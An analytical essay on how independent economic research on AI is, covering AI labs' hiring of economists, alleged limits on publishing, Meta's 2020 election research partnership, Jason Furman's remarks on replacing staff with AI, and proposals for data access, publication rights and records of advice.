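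Government researchers collect their own data. Hindustan Times mentions surveys of AI adoption by America's Census Bureau and Statistics Canada, questions about AI in the Bank of England's monthly panel of businesspeople, and a new British institute for AI economics. But governments can dislike what their experts find. In August 2025, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after weak jobs figures, which he called rigged without offering evidence. His chief economist, Stephen Miran, did not repeat the accusation in the interview reported in Axios' *Top White House economist* (2025). A statistician who saw this may hesitate to publish evidence that AI is destroying jobs.

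### The companies' new economists

OpenAI hired its first chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji of Duke University, in 2024. When it disbanded the group that housed its economic research team, it moved the team under him (Fortune, 2024). Hiring sped up in 2026. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Google recruited Alex Imas after May, and that Anthropic recruited Anton Korinek and Charles Jones. All three are on leave from their universities. Jones's models of growth and extinction risk predate his new job, but anyone citing his later work on AI risk will have to consider who employs him. He also sits on a Federal Reserve task force on AI, as an independent expert according to Anthropic.

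A few dozen economists have joined the big AI labs, according to a rough count by *The Economist*, reprinted in *Hindustan Times*. Even fairly junior ones can earn $300,000 a year.

Some of these posts exist to advise the company and others to inform the public. Google DeepMind advertised for a "Chief AGI Economist" to simulate economies in which AI can do most work. According to Business Today, the advertisement said the work would inform both the company's strategy and public debate. The subjects listed in OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the research team's account of its work, include jobs, the adoption of AI by firms and the acceleration of research. *The “How” and “Why”* says the team aims to help people and policymakers make better choices, and doesn't mention which models OpenAI should train or release. At Anthropic, Peter McCrory's team hopes to inform the company's own decisions,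 as its project on steering AI shows.

There is little public evidence that research by social scientists or economists has changed an AI company's decision. The clearest cases concern how models behave, such as the principle Anthropic added to Claude's constitution after consulting the public. The training pauses and delayed releases of 2026 followed break-ins, security tests and worries about alignment, and no published economic study appears to have caused any of them. Companies rarely explain who advised them, so economists may have had more influence in private. Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI helping shape how it built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She resigned in February 2026 after the company put advertisements in ChatGPT. She doesn't object to advertising itself, but doubts that OpenAI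 still wants to address the larger problems AI may cause.

### What inside access gives and what it costs

An economist inside a laboratory can study millions of conversations, the company's own use of AI agents, and models that nobody outside has seen. This access is a great advantage in answering questions about the company itself. For example, estimating how easily AI labour can replace computing power in research requires spending records that outsiders don't have.

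Usage data help less with questions about the rest of the economy, because they don't show what happens to people's jobs. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that at a summit in India in February she had to explain this limit to policymakers.

The main drawback of moving into industry may be that the public learns less. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to American employment records. After a permanent move from a university to industry, researchers published 65 per cent fewer papers a year and obtained 530 per cent more patents. Their earnings rose by 63 per cent relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. Patents rose from a low base, and the share of researchers who patent grew by only six percentage points.

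*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, a separate study of 150,000 computer scientists, also found that those who moved to top technology firms published less afterwards. Neither study covers economists, who seldom patent anything. Researchers who were already losing interest in academic papers may also be more likely to leave academia. But if an economist's output fell by the same 65 per cent, the public would gain from the move only if internal data made each remaining paper nearly three times as useful. That is plausible for a paper on how fast AI research is accelerating, but much less plausible for one on how to tax robots.

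### Cunningham's departure from OpenAI

Publishing less does more harm if the missing papers are not a random selection. Tom Cunningham, whose work on self-improving AI appeared earlier, left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, reportedly frustrated by limits on what he could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". This account comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relies on sources who spoke to *WIRED*. The sources said at least one colleague had also left, and some thought OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses.

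OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should still discuss hard subjects, but that people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it also puts AI into the world. Taking responsibility could mean publishing bad news with a plan for dealing with it, which would be reasonable if the plan arrived quickly. It could also become a reason to withhold findings about any problem the company hasn't solved.

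A company can publish more research and still mislead its readers. Suppose it completes 20 sound studies, ten reassuring and ten worrying. If it publishes all the reassuring ones and three of the others, 77 per cent of the published papers are reassuring, although every one is accurate. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened at OpenAI, because they don't know how many studies it began.

Other evidence of interference is suggestive but hard to check. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, wrote in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that one reason he left in 2024 was to have more freedom to publish, though he still thought OpenAI was an exciting place to work. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish, but he didn't name the companies.

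Stephen Casper of Harvard said that most people on his old floor at MIT could imagine working for Anthropic one day, and that this may affect which questions they study and which policies they recommend. Publication rights for employees would not address this influence, because it doesn't depend on censorship.

### Studying Facebook with Facebook's permission

Researchers have tried to get a company's data without joining its staff. The most ambitious attempt was a study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. Facebook (2020) promised that the researchers would register their plans in advance and publish in open-access journals. It also invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly.

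Wagner observed the Meta 2020 US election research partnership for more than 500 hours and interviewed 41 people. He described its terms in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta paid for the study, but the outside academics took no money from the company and had the final say on research design, interpretation and wording. Meta could refuse anything that threatened users' privacy or broke a legal obligation. It also refused to let the academics design and test new versions of its products, so they could study what happened when people left Facebook but not whether a better Facebook would do less harm.

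Meta's staff ran the analyses on individual users' data while the academics checked the code, sometimes by watching a shared screen. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer anything. Meta refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After a journal accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

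The order of the papers mattered too. Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first, and had told Wagner they expected those to show the smallest effects. The experiments were quicker to analyse, which was a good scientific reason to start with them. But the first four papers, published in July 2023, led to headlines suggesting that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation. Nick Clegg, a Meta executive, made claims about the papers that Wagner and the journal *Science* thought went too far.

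Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it had "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for later partnerships.

In one experiment, some Facebook users saw posts in reverse chronological order while others kept the normal feed, where the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 per cent lower. But Meta had made 63 temporary changes to the normal feed around the election to limit misinformation, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). They estimated that the share of untrustworthy news fell by about 24 per cent in that period.

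If the changes caused all of that fall and applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed's share would have been only 22 per cent lower without them (0.591 / 0.76 = 0.78). This correction is rough because the two studies measured untrustworthy content differently and their dates don't match exactly. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, but Meta had no duty to register changes to the feed they were measuring.

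The project was also slow. The paper on how misinformation spread came out in December 2024, a month after the next presidential election, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. A working paper by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) followed in May. If a study of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch had taken as long as the first four papers, it would have come out in July 2025. Meta didn't repeat the partnership for the 2024 election, which Tech Policy Press complained about in *We Know a Little About Meta’s Break Glass Measures*.

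### Are economists asking the wrong questions?

Better access does little good if researchers don't study what decision-makers most need to know. Joel Becker, a former economist who works with Cunningham at METR, thinks the profession is failing in this way. His blog post *Economists, mobilize* starts from Cunningham's argument that if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will surpass people at virtually all non-physical tasks within ten years, economists should treat it as urgently as they treated Covid or would have treated the Second World War.

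Becker wants economists to work on three questions: how soon AI could sharply speed up AI research, how quickly superintelligence might follow, and what governments should do about either. He considers studies of past AI systems much less important. He values research on jobs mainly where it shows what AI companies will be able to produce. He tells economists to accept that some colleagues will think they are cranks.

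Economists have been slower to study AI than they were to study Covid. Two months into the pandemic, close to a third of new NBER working papers dealt with it in some way. Hindustan Times reports that in 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, the NBER still published more papers about Covid than about AI.

The same article gives two reasons for holding back. Covid appeared in the data almost at once, whereas AI has hardly shown up in national statistics. Economists also point out that earlier technologies took effect slowly. In Britain, decades passed before the inventions of the industrial revolution led to faster growth. In a University of Chicago survey, only 11 per cent of leading economists agreed that AI would substantially raise unemployment in advanced countries over the next decade.

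A third reason is that young economists need published papers to get permanent posts, and journals are more likely to accept a careful study of last year's model than a guess about the next one. The Facebook project had a similar problem. An assistant professor was lead author on its most comprehensive paper and needed it for tenure, but the quicker experiments came first.

Researchers have good reason to keep their conclusions modest when data is lacking, but not to ignore the subject. Becker's suggestions include randomised trials of AI in technical work and repeated surveys of the same workers, which would produce the missing data. His ranking of questions is less convincing as advice to the whole profession. A finance ministry has to set benefits and taxes even if superintelligence never arrives, and it needs the labour research he ranks second to do that. His case is strongest for economists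 with permanent posts, because they can keep their jobs if a project fails.

### Furman's choice between staff and AI

Perhaps AI could make up for the shortage of economists. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to 2017, said in October 2026 that if he were running it today, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose current AI systems rather than 20 staff who had or were pursuing economics doctorates. The council had about 35 people when he was chair.

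The reaction was mostly negative, including from friends. Furman admits in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026) that his example closed off the conversation he wanted to start, but he defends the claim. He thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what his council did. He estimates that AI could do 95 per cent of his own first job there, which was mostly tracking data and drafting memos and speeches for senior economists.

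Some critics replied that AI could more easily replace the chair than the staff. Furman disagrees, because a chair spends most of the time briefing the president, testifying to Congress and persuading people in meetings. He also distinguishes what AI could do from what a government should let it do. He learned to be a chair partly by working as a junior staffer, so a council that stopped hiring junior staff would have to find its future chairs elsewhere.

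A council that used a commercial model to help it advise on AI would be relying on one company's product to judge how strictly to regulate that company and its rivals. Copies of the same model are also likely to share mistakes that economists with different training might catch in each other's work. The council could reduce both problems by comparing models from several developers and keeping enough people to check the work. But faster analysis wouldn't give the council the companies' data or make anyone act on its advice.

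### Making advice more independent

Akcigit and colleagues' study shows one way to give researchers access to confidential data. The US Census Bureau let them link publications to individuals' earnings using anonymised identifiers, then checked that the results revealed nobody's private information. Two of the four authors had worked at the Bureau, so access wasn't equally open, but the Bureau had no obvious stake in what AI companies pay. A similar body could link AI usage records to payroll records without giving the combined file to the AI company or the employers.

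The law should require such access, because a company can withdraw a voluntary offer. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a Facebook dataset that the company had stopped updating in 2022. They see promise in the European Union's Digital Services Act and a proposed American law on platform transparency, if governments enforce them properly.

Researchers also need the right to publish. A company has legitimate reasons to object to some passages. For example, a paper on misuse could explain how to get past a model's filters. A contract could give the company 30 days to object on grounds of privacy, security or trade secrets, and let an outside arbiter settle disputes. But if the company plans to release the model in three weeks, a paper held for 30 days would come out too late to inform that decision. The researchers should be able to send the draft to the board and the regulator immediately, in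 confidence, while the public version waits.

Registering plans in advance, as the researchers in the biology trial did, would also expose missing results. If the company with 20 studies had registered all of them, readers would know that seven were missing and could ask why. The company should also register every change it makes to its product during a study. Better still, AI developers can keep an unchanged copy of the model for the experiment.

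Wagner's first condition for independence was outside funding. The academics in the Facebook project could refuse Meta's money only because their universities had resources, which he noted many researchers in other countries don't have. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the revenue of an AI company that takes in 50 billion dollars a year would raise 50 million dollars annually, and a public research council could distribute it without consulting the company. Researchers might still hope to work for the company later, so the council should at least require them to disclose any talks about employment.

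The least expensive remedy is to require companies to record how they used advice. Before a major training run or release, a company would list the recommendations it had received, who made them, which ones it rejected and why. The regulator would get the list immediately, and the public would get a version without security details six months later. Outsiders could then find out whether economists and other social scientists had influenced the decision, which is nearly impossible now.

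A company might respond by asking for less advice or by getting it in unrecorded conversations. Advisers who expect publication may also become vaguer. The law could limit both problems by requiring the company to ask outsiders a few specific questions, such as who would bear the losses if its safeguards failed. It should also protect a company from being sued merely for recording a warning. Otherwise, the company's lawyers will stop people from putting warnings in writing.
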